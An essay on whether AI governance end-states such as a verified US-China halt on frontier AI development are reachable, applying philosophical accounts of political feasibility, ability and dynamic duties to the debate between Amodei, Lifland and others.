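# Whether AI governance end-states can be reached by feasible steps

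## The question: end-states, paths and steps

AI governance covers the laws, treaties, institutions and company practices through which people try to control how artificial intelligence develops. Writers in the field often describe a lasting arrangement under which advanced AI would be safe, then work backwards to what would have to happen first. People who agree about whether such an arrangement would be good often disagree about the separate question of whether anyone can get there from here.

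A dispute from late 2026 is typical. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, wants the industry to slow down, but his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) replied a day later for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland argued that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. Development should resume, in Lifland's view, only if the talks fail and the Chinese Communist Party seems determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the US can manage without losing. Amodei and Lifland thus disagree about whether anyone can know that a stop is infeasible before trying to achieve one.

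### The AI background

The systems at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. A few American companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not closely follow American work.

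Training these models takes compute, meaning specialised chips and the amount of calculation they perform. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese laboratories and supports export controls against them, says that they have world-class talent and are behind because they lack compute. Compute is also easier to control than talent or ideas. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* points out that only one firm, ASML in the Netherlands, supplies the most advanced machines for printing chips. Training a model far beyond today's frontier would also tie up hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and governments can hope to count and withhold that many chips.

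Superintelligence means AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. But the US government now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that the US and China agreed on in September 2026 covers ordinary AI as well.

People want an end-state to remove dangers such as misuse of AI by malicious people, conflict between states, and human extinction caused by a superintelligence whose goals conflict with ours. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, adds serious economic disruption, and worries in particular about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds the next generation of AI faster than people can learn to understand and control it.

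The recurring example will be the verified halt proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research, and check that members comply, until development could go ahead safely.

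### What the two sides disagree about

People who say "a US-China halt is politically impossible" and people who say "it is impossible only until people try" are often talking about different things, even though their claims look contradictory.

People who argue about a pause sometimes have different goals in mind. In Astral Codex Ten Podcast's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026), a supporter proposes a mutually enforceable agreement with China, and an opponent replies that America can't pause unilaterally. That may be true, but it isn't an objection to a mutual agreement. Supporters also mean different things by "pause". The researchers writing in Mint want to stop the training of new frontier models while people keep using approved ones. The computer scientist David Krueger, quoted in The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*, wants an immediate and indefinite international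 moratorium on frontier development.

Others disagree about one step, the agreement between Washington and Beijing. A week before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, the experts in Forlini's *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) thought a slowdown deal unlikely, and none came. The two governments settled on further talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with no enforcement or verification (War on the Rocks, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that this may be close to the most the current relationship can accommodate. This is decent evidence about these two leaders in 2026, but weaker evidence about what their successors could do, or what the same two would do after a serious accident.

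It is also unclear how much depends on this step. A halt led by both countries needs it, but a slowdown may not. ChinaTalk's analysis concludes that the US could slow down alone and probably keep its lead, partly because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to learn from. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so a deal is likely necessary. Amodei expects even an extra year or two, used well, to greatly reduce the danger. Much of this political disagreement therefore depends on the technical question of how long it will take to learn to make a superintelligence safe.

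People also disagree about timing. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, but that slowing down makes sense now. An essay in Persuasion calling for a global moratorium argues for acting quickly because building frontier AI is now an industrial process big enough to monitor, but better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make monitoring impossible, possibly within a few years. If that is right, a halt could become impossible to monitor before politicians are ready to agree to one.

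Governments must also be willing to act. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports that both governments reject slowing down. Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy", and Beijing regards calls for a slower pace as an American attempt to assert dominance. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on superintelligence, attribute such refusals to what leaders believe about the risk. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of their book, they concede that a state might gamble if it saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. They think the real odds are far worse, and that leaders who understood this would not defect from a ban, since even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons.

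North Korea is an awkward example because it built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law, and building is what a halt would forbid. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that building a superintelligence, unlike building a bomb, is itself self-destructive. But a halt would then depend on leaders coming to believe that, and a milder belief in danger has not been enough. Xi publicly warned of a "loss of control" in June 2026, and China still refused to slow down. Philosophers define feasibility differently, and whether a step that leaders could take but won't counts as infeasible depends on the definition.

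### End-states, paths and reachability

An *end-state* is a lasting arrangement for governing advanced AI that a policy is meant to bring about. The verified halt is an end-state, whereas the US-China incident channel is at most a measure on the way to one. A *step* is something that an agent or group does, such as passing a law or signing a treaty, and a *path* is an ordered set of steps from the present to the end-state. A *precondition* is something that must be true before a later step can succeed. Earlier steps can create some preconditions, while others exist for reasons unrelated to AI governance. The chip industry's reliance on one Dutch supplier is an example of the second kind, and it may not last.

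An end-state is *reachable* if at least one path to it can be completed in the time available, and every step on that path is feasible when it has to be taken. A step is *feasible*, roughly, if some agent or group could bring it about.

Under this definition, proving that an end-state is unreachable is harder than people tend to assume, because it requires ruling out every path, while a single workable path is enough to prove that it is reachable. Pointing to a step that nobody can take this year doesn't rule out every path, since another path may avoid the step, or the step may become feasible later. But failing to prove that an end-state is unreachable doesn't show that a workable path exists.

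A list of proposals in order of difficulty is a path only if achieving each one helps to bring about the next. This condition applies to the four levels of agreement with China that Amodei has suggested. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* gives the first three, starting with the most feasible: a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, then testing of models before release, then a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. The fourth is a full pause.

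That is doubtful for the speed limit. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares it with SALT, the Cold War arms talks that Amodei offers as a model. SALT capped missiles, which satellites could count, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one answering users' questions. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 similarly left out underground nuclear tests because nobody could detect them from a distance. A speed limit therefore requires a way of measuring self-improvement, and neither of the two easier agreements obviously supplies one. Amodei's proposal to have outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, with the access of an employee, might do so, because they could see what a satellite can't. For an agreement with China, though, the Chinese companies would have to let them in too.

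### Would it be good, would it last, can we get there?

Amodei calls a stop "infeasible and undesirable", but the reasons he gives mostly support "undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. The benefits and the prospects for safety bear on whether a stop would be worth having, not on whether governments could agree to one. The point about authoritarian states bears on feasibility only if we also assume that those states would carry on regardless. Lifland wants to test that assumption by negotiating.

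A person can answer the two questions differently. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander thinks a global pause is the best plan available but probably won't happen. Proving to Alexander that a pause is unlikely would therefore not change his view.

Whether an arrangement would last is a separate question from whether we can get to it from where we are. The first is usually called *stability* and the second *accessibility*. Some critics grant that a pause is feasible in principle but deny that the US and China, each afraid of falling behind, could sustain it. Mint replies that controls on chip production could hold a pause in place for a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Other people worry that a stop would last too long. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements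 with people around me*, considers that risk low because people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters think.

The three questions are distinct, but the answer to one can change the answer to another. A government that expects an agreement to collapse has little reason to give anything up for it, so doubts about stability make the agreement less accessible. An agreement is also less accessible if leaders think it undesirable.

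### Theories of victory

Katzke and Bullock (2024), writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, made the best-known attempt to consider end-states and paths together. They borrow the military term *theory of victory* for an endgame combined with a strategy for reaching it. An endgame, as they define it, is an end-state that provides *existential security*, meaning that existential risk from AI (the risk of extinction or a comparable, irreversible catastrophe) is negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough that humanity can plan its future carefully. They argue that it is easier to work towards one positive goal than to avoid a list of disasters. Naming the goal also exposes conflicts between groups that are pursuing incompatible endgames, perhaps without noticing.

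Their first criterion for an endgame is existential security. Keeping risk at a moderate level is not enough, because any constant risk makes catastrophe almost certain given enough time. They ask for an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. If the yearly risk is a constant *p*, the expected time to failure is 1/*p* years and the chance of surviving a century is (1 − *p*)^100. An expected 300 years means about a 28 percent chance of failure in the first century, and an expected 1,000 years means about 10 percent. Few people would call either figure negligible, so the lower end of the range makes sense mainly for an arrangement meant to buy time, such as the verified halt.

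The second criterion is that an endgame should keep humanity's options open. A world safe from AI but permanently stuck under a tyranny, or even just under mediocre institutions, would not count as victory.

A strategy has to be plausible, which excludes persuading every major AI company to stop immediately and voluntarily. It also has to be prescriptive, so hoping for an unforeseen technical barrier doesn't qualify, because it doesn't tell anybody what to do. Finally, the whole theory should be robust, meaning that it works across all plausible scenarios, whether advanced AI arrives soon or late and whether making it safe is easy or hard. Katzke and Bullock expect that no single plan will manage this, and that a robust theory will look more like a set of conditional plans, with different endgames for different scenarios.

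They discuss three candidate end-states without choosing between them. Under a moratorium, international coordination keeps AI development below some threshold indefinitely. The verified halt is an end-state of this kind. Under an "AI Leviathan", a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, prevents anyone else from building dangerous AI. Under defensive acceleration, governments and developers favour protective technologies so that defence stays permanently ahead of attack.

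Plausibility is a looser test than reachability, because a strategy can be plausible in outline when nobody has checked whether each step is feasible when it comes. Katzke and Bullock concede that the Leviathan strategy in particular leaves open who should build the Leviathan and when to give it power.

A more basic objection is that theories of victory are borrowed from war, where soldiers form them by studying campaigns that failed, and that there is nothing to study for superintelligence because nobody has ever governed it.

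There is some history to study, though not much. In the 1940s several eminent people proposed what amounted to theories of victory over nuclear weapons, which Katzke and Bullock review. The physicist Niels Bohr tried to arrange cooperation with the Soviet Union before an arms race began. President Roosevelt was interested, but the plan failed after a bad meeting with Winston Churchill. Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to use its temporary monopoly on the bomb to impose disarmament and put the world's uranium under an international authority, much as advocates of a halt now want to control chips. Einstein rejected that course as preventive war, and the Soviet test of 1949 ended the monopoly. The world ended up with deterrence, which does not provide existential security because it relies on leaders behaving rationally. In each case we can tell roughly which step failed and when, which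 is the kind of lesson that people who raise the objection say is missing.

It is uncertain how far the lesson from nuclear weapons applies to AI. Nuclear weapons have one use and are hard to make, whereas advanced AI would be useful for almost everything, and a thief can copy a trained model. Both differences make a halt harder. However, a state that builds a superintelligence may lose control of it, which gives even a selfish government a reason for restraint that the builders of the bomb did not have. The nuclear record also consists mostly of failures, with a partial success in limiting the spread of the weapons, so it offers more evidence about how such plans fail than about how to make one work. But every other strategy for superintelligence, including racing to build it first, has the same shortage of precedents. This shortage justifies low confidence in any estimate of which end-states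 are reachable, but it is a poor reason to avoid specifying which one to aim for.

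## What makes a political goal feasible

People usually stop considering a political goal once they judge it infeasible. Many philosophers accept some version of the principle that "ought" implies "can". Under that principle, if governments cannot bring about a halt, it isn't true that they ought to. Whether a goal can be ruled out this way depends on what "can" means, a question political philosophers gave little sustained attention until the last two decades or so. They have since proposed several definitions, and the same goal can be feasible under one and infeasible under another.

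### Possible, likely, or likely if tried

On the most permissive definition, a goal is feasible if neither logic nor the laws of nature rule it out. *Feasibility in Action and Attitude* (Brennan and Southwood, 2007) rejects this definition with the example of a person with no medical training who attempts brain surgery. Some sequence of hand movements would save the patient, and the amateur could physically make each of them, so success is possible, but nobody would call the operation feasible for this person.

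The philosopher David Wiens has a narrower version, which Southwood considers the best developed of its kind in *The feasibility issue*. For Wiens, a goal is feasible only if people could reach it with the resources they have or could make from them. These resources include technology, institutions and motivation as well as money. The condition doesn't exclude flukes, since anyone who can buy ten lottery tickets has the resources to win ten lotteries in one day, so Wiens treats it as necessary for feasibility but not sufficient.

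Brennan and Southwood argue that an unlikely action can still be feasible, so we can't rule out flukes by defining "feasible" as "likely". Their example is a father who would rather stay in bed than watch his daughter play hockey. He almost certainly won't go, but nothing prevents him, and it would be odd to call his going infeasible. *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility* (Carey 2025) quotes a similar example from David Estlund, in which dancing like a chicken in front of your boss is easy, though you will almost certainly never do it. Estlund distinguishes being unwilling to act from being unable to. If unwillingness made an action infeasible, people could escape an obligation simply by being unwilling enough to meet it.

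Brennan and Southwood therefore ask how likely success would be if the agent tried. A goal is feasible for an agent when

P(outcome | agent tries)

is reasonably high, where the vertical bar means "given that". Some invented numbers show why this works better. Suppose the father has a 2 percent chance of trying to get to the game and a 98 percent chance of getting there if he tries. Suppose the amateur surgeon has a 90 percent chance of trying, because the patient is dying and nobody else is around, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. Neither outcome can happen without an attempt, so

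P(outcome) = P(agent tries) × P(outcome | agent tries),

which is about 2 percent for the father and 0.009 percent for the surgeon. Both outcomes are very unlikely, but for different reasons. More motivation would get the father to the game, whereas no amount of motivation would make the amateur a surgeon. The conditional probability separates the two cases, and neither bare possibility nor bare likelihood does.

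"Trying" here has to mean sustained effort. A government that opens talks and walks out after a week has tried in some sense, but we learn little from its failure about what it could have achieved. Estlund's version of the definition is that the agent would tend to succeed if it tried and did not give up.

The formula is also easy to misread. The relevant number is the probability of success if a president tried for a halt now, with Beijing uninterested. This differs from the success rate across all situations in which a president tries, which might be quite high because presidents tend to attempt hard treaties when the other side has already shown interest. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, notes that decision theorists have run into various problems with conditionals, and suggests that if the same problems affect feasibility, the conditional probability should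 be replaced with a counterfactual, a claim about what would happen if the agent acted.

### Hard and soft constraints

Some obstacles make success impossible, while others only make it less likely. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, base two tests on this difference. One is binary, with a yes-or-no answer: a goal fails if it conflicts with a *hard constraint*, which the agent cannot overcome. The other is scalar, a matter of degree. It ranks goals by how probably an agent would achieve them by trying, given the *soft constraints*, which are obstacles that people can weaken or work around. In Lawford-Smith's notation, slightly simplified:

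- **Binary:** O is feasible if and only if some agent has an available action A such that P(O | A) > 0.
- **Scalar:** the feasibility of O = P(O | the best action available to any agent).

The laws of logic and nature are permanent hard constraints. Other hard constraints are temporary, such as the absolute limit of a budget or a workforce, and some apply only to a particular agent, such as not speaking a language. If a halt had to start next month and needed several thousand trained inspectors, the shortage of inspectors would be a hard constraint today but perhaps no constraint in ten years. Some critics consider the distinction between hard and soft constraints false, but Silva rejects this criticism in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*. The line between them does depend on the deadline, since training enough inspectors may be impossible in a month but only expensive over a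 decade.

Soft constraints are mostly economic, institutional and cultural. Socialist reforms are possible in a capitalist economy, for example, but the economy and the people who support it make them less likely to succeed.

Lawford-Smith thinks the scalar test is far more useful in politics, and illustrates this with a vineyard whose grapes will soon go bad. A fruit-pickers' union with no other work will almost certainly pick them all if it tries, while one person working alone almost certainly won't. Yet both cases pass the binary test unless we assign the lone picker a probability of exactly zero. A binary test weak enough to avoid excluding good goals by mistake excludes almost nothing, so it is more useful to ask how feasible a goal is.

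Whether a political goal is feasible depends on which agent is pursuing it. Lawford-Smith leaves out that agent's own motivation and counts everyone else's as a soft constraint. It is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to let North Koreans leave the country, because he would succeed if he chose to. It is not very feasible for Australia to take in North Korean immigrants, because that depends on Kim letting them leave, and Australia has little influence over him.

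Effort doesn't count against feasibility either. Lawford-Smith imagines a man who could try to save his marriage by staging his wife's favourite opera. This would take all his time and money, but he has just enough of both, so staging it is feasible. Betting all your money on black at a casino takes no effort, but the chance of doubling it is slightly under half. By the same reasoning, a treaty could still be feasible even if a president had to give up every other item on the agenda to get it, though that sacrifice is a reason to hesitate.

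### Reaching a goal, keeping it, and what it costs on the way

Accessibility clearly belongs to feasibility, and Lawford-Smith makes it relative to an agent, who must have some available action that could produce the outcome. Philosophers disagree more about stability. Some prefer to treat it as part of desirability, because a short-lived success isn't worth much. Lawford-Smith keeps it within feasibility, because a political proposal usually has an intended duration, stated or not. If both governments try to establish a halt, they may be likely to sign one but unlikely to have it still in force after twenty years. The second probability is the relevant one for someone who advocates the halt as an end-state.

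In *Envisioning Real Utopias* (2010), the sociologist Erik Olin Wright asks whether an alternative is *desirable*, whether it is *viable*, meaning that it would keep producing the benefits people wanted from it, and whether it is *achievable*, meaning that people could get to it from here. Achievability is close to accessibility, but viability requires more than stability. A halt treaty that stayed in force for decades while its members secretly trained forbidden models would be stable but not viable. Wright also thought that what people can achieve depends partly on what they believe would work. If so, a credible design for a halt might make a halt more achievable, even when no government is asking for one.

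Juha Räikkä also counts the moral costs of the transition. On this view, a goal is infeasible if people can't reach it without unacceptable costs. Southwood groups this view with other "cost-based" accounts. If one country could impose a halt only by bombing the other's data centres, the halt would be infeasible in this sense, however good the world would be afterwards.

Räikkä is right that anyone judging an end-state should also consider the path to it, but it is less clear that the path's costs belong in the definition of "feasible". Whether an action would be terrible seems separate from whether anyone can do it. If every alternative were worse, governments would have to consider the costly option, which makes little sense if it is infeasible. Southwood reports that Lindauer and Southwood found people reluctant to call a very costly proposal feasible, but that this reluctance could disappear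 when the costs were spelled out. That suggests people were using "infeasible" to hint at the costs, and no longer needed to once the costs were explicit. It is clearer to call a path with unacceptable costs feasible and say that nobody should take it.

### Agents that can't bring themselves to try

A different kind of case poses a problem for Brennan and Southwood's definition. In *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, Southwood describes Alarice, a concert pianist who plays the hardest pieces with ease but never plays Chopsticks, because it reminds her of something unspeakable from her childhood. Her probability of succeeding if she tried to play it is close to 1, but she is psychologically incapable of trying. Southwood concludes that playing Chopsticks is not feasible for her.

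Defenders of the definition can allow exceptions for extreme cases, as Estlund and Lawford-Smith do, but both insist that ordinary reluctance never makes an action infeasible. To distinguish extreme cases from ordinary reluctance, Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, proposes an incentive test. An agent is merely unwilling if some conceivable incentive would get it to act, even one that nobody could offer, such as immortality. For example, someone who normally can't approach a spider but would do it for the sake of their child is able to approach it. But no reward could keep a person awake until they died of exhaustion.

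The test must be adjusted for people who refuse on principle, because murder may be feasible for you even if nothing could induce you to commit it. Stemplowska therefore asks what such a person would do if they didn't think the action wrong. Guillery, in *The Concept of Feasibility*, objects that this adjustment isn't enough, because someone might be so stubborn about a morally unimportant project that no incentive could make them drop it, even though they could easily do so if they wanted to. The objection seems correct, but such people are rare.

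Governments that refuse a halt mostly seem unwilling rather than unable by Stemplowska's test, because we can easily conceive of an incentive that would persuade them to accept one, such as proof that the next model would kill everyone. But the test doesn't require the incentive to be available, so we can learn very little from it about what diplomats can accomplish.

### How likely is "reasonably likely"?

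Brennan and Southwood don't say how probable success must be for a goal to be feasible. Stemplowska assumes at least 50 percent for convenience but is open to a higher or lower figure. In her example, two people in separate rooms, unable to communicate, each face a row of numbered buttons, and they save a life if they press the same number. If they choose at random from 1,000 buttons, their chance is 1 in 1,000, and saving the life doesn't seem feasible. With two buttons, their chance is 1 in 2, and many people would call saving the life feasible. There is no obvious number of buttons at which the answer changes.

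Feasibility also depends on the number of attempts. In Guillery's example, a snooker player who makes a tricky shot one time in eight would need luck to make it on the first try, but could feasibly make it within about eight tries. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in eight is 1 − (7/8)^8, or about 66 percent. Rounds of negotiation are not independent, because a failed round can make the next one harder or teach both sides something. Even so, a probability threshold for calling a treaty feasible is hard to interpret unless it specifies how long governments may keep trying.

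Southwood suggests that the threshold could vary with the stakes. Lawford-Smith does not need a threshold for most purposes, because on the scalar view a goal with a low chance of success may be worth pursuing if success would be good enough. A 15 percent chance could justify attempting a treaty that prevents human extinction, even though it would be too low to justify starting to build a bridge. For policy, it is therefore usually better to give the estimated chance of success than to argue about whether the goal counts as "feasible".

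### What people use the word for

Partly because of Alarice, Southwood now defends a different account from the one in the 2007 paper. It starts from how people use claims about feasibility. When we think something is infeasible, we regard deliberating about it as a mistake. If we can't eliminate poverty, deciding not to eliminate it would be as misplaced as deciding to. On this account, feasible actions are the ones worth deliberating about, in the sense that the agent could settle whether they happen by making a decision.

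That excludes actions that the agent can't perform and actions, like Alarice's, that the agent can't decide on. It also excludes flukes such as hitting the bullseye a hundred times in a row blindfolded, because deciding to do that would hardly ever lead to doing it. It includes the lazy father's trip. It also includes actions that demand great sacrifice and even wicked actions, because a decision could bring them about even though they may be wrong to contemplate.

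Carey objects that people also use feasibility after they have started deliberating, to choose the option with the better chance of success. Southwood could answer that the chance of success is then just one reason among others, whatever we call it. But Carey also has other uses in mind, including blame, prediction and comparison with something that has already worked elsewhere. Suppose campaigners want to abolish the death penalty and know that voters respond more to its expense than to appeals to human dignity. The voters could respond to dignity, and we may blame them for not doing so, but the campaigners would still be irresponsible to plan as if voters will. Carey thinks plain likelihood is the right measure for planning.

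Southwood denies that blame tracks feasibility, because we blame people for failing to do things they themselves made infeasible. Carey replies that we do so only because those things were feasible at some earlier time. This seems right, so even a judgment of blame has to specify when the action was feasible.

Guillery goes further and argues that "feasible" has no single correct meaning, because whether a goal is feasible depends on what we hold fixed. For example, a small party in parliament might want participatory democracy. If we hold public opinion, the voting system and the other parties fixed, this goal is infeasible, and the party shouldn't waste its time assembling a coalition to vote for it. But if the party is deciding whether to campaign for years to change public opinion, it makes no sense to hold public opinion fixed, and the relevant limits may be deep facts about human nature.

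Once we have chosen the facts, Guillery defines a feasible outcome as one that the agent could bring about through intentional action, by competence and not by luck. This is a refined version of "feasible means possible", and it handles the amateur surgeon without any reference to trying. But the main lesson carries over to the conditional definition, which we can write as

P(outcome by date T | agent A tries, facts F stay fixed).

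Two people who seem to disagree about feasibility may have filled in A, F or T differently.

### "A US-China halt is not feasible"

The definitions give this sentence quite different meanings.

| What "feasible" means | What the sentence claims | Is it true in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | Logic or the laws of nature rule out a halt | No |
| Likely | A halt probably won't happen in the next few years | Yes, on present evidence |
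| Likely to succeed if a campaign group tries | The group's best efforts would probably fail | Yes, in the short run |
| Likely to succeed if Washington tries | Beijing would probably refuse, or the deal would collapse | Probably, while Beijing's views stay fixed; less clear if they can change |
| Likely to succeed if both governments try | A halt would probably fail even with both committed to it | Disputed; much depends on verification |
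| Achievable at an acceptable moral cost | Every path to a halt would do too much harm | Not for a negotiated halt, on most views |
| Worth deliberating about | No decision by the two governments could bring a halt about | Only if their disagreement is intractable |

The evidence most often cited for the sentence is that both governments rejected a slowdown in September 2026. This directly supports the second row. It also bears on the third and fourth, because a campaigner or an American president has to treat Beijing's attitude as a constraint. It hardly bears on the fifth. If the objection to a halt is that both governments are unwilling, they are in the father's position, and their unwillingness does not excuse them. Anyone who says a halt is infeasible even if both sides try needs a different argument, such as the difficulty of detecting secret training.

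The last row is less straightforward. Southwood suggests that intractable disagreement may put some goals out of reach, such as an agreement between the United States and China over the South China Sea, because no joint deliberation could end in a joint decision. A halt may be another such goal. But one unsuccessful summit doesn't show that the disagreement is intractable, and even if the disagreement is intractable, each government can still sensibly deliberate about what to offer the other.

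Southwood also lists common mistakes in judging feasibility, all of which could affect this sentence. One is to infer that something is infeasible because it is unlikely, and another is to infer this because it would be bad. Anyone who, like Amodei, considers a stop both infeasible and undesirable risks making the second mistake. People also swap one proposal for another without noticing, as when they conclude that a carbon-neutral economy is infeasible because it is infeasible without higher petrol prices. Similarly, a halt without foreign inspectors in American data centres may well be infeasible, but a halt with them is a different proposal. Southwood points out that these mistakes tend to last because we stop thinking about an option once we consider it infeasible.

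### How a goal becomes feasible

A probability that depends on a date and a set of facts can change when somebody changes the facts. Lawford-Smith can't hold a conversation in Portuguese today, but can enrol in a class today and hold the conversation later. Unregistered citizens can't vote, but they can register in a few minutes. In both examples, the goal is infeasible now, but an available step removes the obstacle and makes it feasible. People can also remove soft constraints, though usually more slowly, as when education changes the beliefs that prevented a reform.

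This reasoning can count too many goals as feasible. Global poverty would end if every country took steps it could take now, but Lawford-Smith doesn't want to call ending poverty feasible on that basis. The path relies on many agents who could act but have given no sign that they will. Anyone planning a path that needs their cooperation has to treat it as a constraint, and needs some step that would make them more willing.

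A goal can also stop being feasible. Brennan and Southwood discuss a case from the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong in which Adams has promised to meet Brown at six o'clock but goes to a film at five, in a cinema 65 minutes from the meeting place. Adams could still have kept the promise shortly before five, but by five it is too late, even though nothing about Brown or the meeting place has changed.

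A halt could succeed or fail, depending partly on when it is attempted. If the two governments signed a treaty next month with no way to check each other's data centres, it might fail however sincerely they tried. The same treaty might succeed after five years of training inspectors and testing ways to track chips. But by then, better algorithms and chips might have made monitoring impossible.

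## Sorting steps by who is able to take them

Whether a step is feasible depends on who is supposed to take it. In Silva's example, the US president and a majority in each house of Congress could enact health-care reform by voting and signing, whereas volunteers with day jobs would need years of campaigning and might still fail. Similarly, in AI policy, "we should stop the race" describes a step only if the speaker says who "we" are. Several distinctions from the philosophy of ability help to sort steps by agent.

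### Skill, opportunity and willingness

A trained tennis player at the service line with a racket and a ball has the *specific ability* to serve. The same player away from the court without a racket has only the *general ability*, which is the skill without the chance to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) credits this distinction to the philosophers Tony Honoré and Alfred Mele. An agency with trained inspectors but no right to enter a data centre has only a general ability to verify a halt. A treaty granting entry could give it the specific ability without further training.

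Simon Kittle adds that abilities differ in the range of conditions under which they work. A tennis player who can serve only on calm days has a more *local* ability than one who can also serve in a gale. An inspection method that works only when the company cooperates is local in this sense. It is of limited use for a halt because the companies that most need inspecting have something to hide.

An agent has to be able to decide to act as well as to carry out the action, and being able to decide is different from being willing. *Justice and Feasibility* (Gilabert, 2017) divides bringing about an outcome into deciding to act, acting, and getting the desired result. Workers who could win a pay rise by striking may still struggle to start the strike, because each is tempted to let the others take the risk. Similarly, a company that plans to pause could fail to make the decision, fail to keep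 to it for months while competitors release new models, or complete the pause without making the world safer.

Difficulty makes a step less feasible, but a high cost doesn't. Stemplowska borrows this distinction from the philosopher G. A. Cohen: taking a friend from Oxford to Heathrow on a bicycle is difficult but not costly, whereas kissing a frog is easy but costly, because it is disgusting. Stopping a training run might cost a company billions, but its engineers already know how to do it. Working out remotely what a data centre is computing is difficult even for a government willing to pay for the answer.

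### Becoming able

Some agents can't take a step now but can make themselves able to take it later. Gilabert defines *power* over an outcome as the extent to which an agent can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. *Dynamic power* is the extent to which the agent can change its circumstances now so that it has more or less of that power later. For example, workers campaigned for the vote and then used it to win minimum pay, shorter hours and safer workplaces.

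Gilabert argues that agents can have *dynamic duties* to use this power. If a goal is important enough, being unable to achieve it yet may be a reason to develop the ability rather than drop the goal. Gilabert is writing about social justice, but the argument seems to apply equally to preventing a catastrophe. For example, a government that ought to help verify a halt but can't may have a duty to train inspectors.

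Dynamic duties can also change which step is best now. Suppose an agent can now reach either Q or S. S is better than Q, but the best outcome, R, is accessible only from Q. Someone who considers only what is feasible today will choose S and lose the chance of R. In AI policy, Q might be a weak inspection treaty that restricts very little but gives inspectors practice in a rival's data centres. S might be a strict domestic law that reduces the danger more this year but doesn't help anyone check on a rival.

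Gilabert doesn't conclude that we should always choose Q. Q might violate people's rights, become permanent, or lead to catastrophe instead of R. Where we can estimate probabilities, Gilabert suggests comparing the expected value of the paths. Where we can't, and the stakes are extremely high, it may be best to choose the path whose worst outcome is least bad. That rule won't settle much about AI, because people disagree about whether to fear extinction after a race more than a permanent tyranny that enforces a halt.

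A dynamic duty can also be a duty to become less powerful, as with eliminating nuclear arsenals. Gilabert imagines Celeste, a gifted party leader who could do more for justice than any successor but is likely to become corrupt after so long in power. Celeste may do better to step down and work on changing the rules that make corruption tempting. A company is in a similar position if it promises to pause at a danger point but expects to give in to competition when it gets there. While it still wants to be stopped, it might do better to give an outside body the authority to stop its training.

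David Wiens objects that the idea of becoming able to reach an outcome is confused. He argues that if steps available today would make an outcome feasible later, the outcome is already feasible today, though indirectly. Gilabert considers this a difference in wording. Silva thinks Wiens is mistaken, and cites same-sex marriage in the United States, which 12.6 percent of Americans supported in 1988 and 54.9 percent in 2014. Legalisation became much more feasible partly because younger, more tolerant generations replaced older ones.

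Same-sex marriage is a poor example of dynamic power, though, because campaigners could not speed up generational turnover. Anyone planning a path should separate the changes someone can make from those people can only wait for, especially if they may have only a few years.

Another objection is that nobody can see far enough ahead to judge what will become feasible. Silva agrees when the period is centuries, but not when it is a few decades. He suggests "sunrise" laws, which legislators pass now but take effect many years later. The delay makes these laws easier to pass because it placates people who would fight an immediate change, and they are most likely to survive where repeal is difficult. For AI, a long delay might also give companies a reason to hurry before the law takes effect.

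### Can "humanity" or "the AI industry" do anything?

In *Abilities and Obligations*, Collins argues that humanity is able to do things even though it has no leader and no way of making a decision. A pianist and a flautist who have never met are able to play a duet together. The participants in a market can standardise the price of milk, and humanity can make the Earth uninhabitable, though no individual can do either.

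Collins gives three reasons for attributing such abilities to the group. The outcome depends on how the members' actions fit together, not just on what each could do alone. Different combinations of people could produce it, so humanity could still wreck the planet if one person stopped flying and another started cutting down trees. The group's ability also explains the outcome better than a long list of individual abilities would. Collins can still deny that volcanoes have abilities, because their eruptions don't result from anyone's intentions.

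Collins argues that a large, unorganised group cannot have obligations, because obligations require the ability to make decisions. On this view, humanity can probably alleviate global warming but has no duty to do so.

In *What 'We'?*, Lawford-Smith (2015) takes the stricter view that an uncoordinated group cannot act at all, so demanding action from it is futile. Suppose three people find a broken-down car that will move only if all three push. Two of them dislike the driver and sit down by the road. The third has no duty to push alone, since the car wouldn't move, and the three have no duty as a group because they aren't organised.

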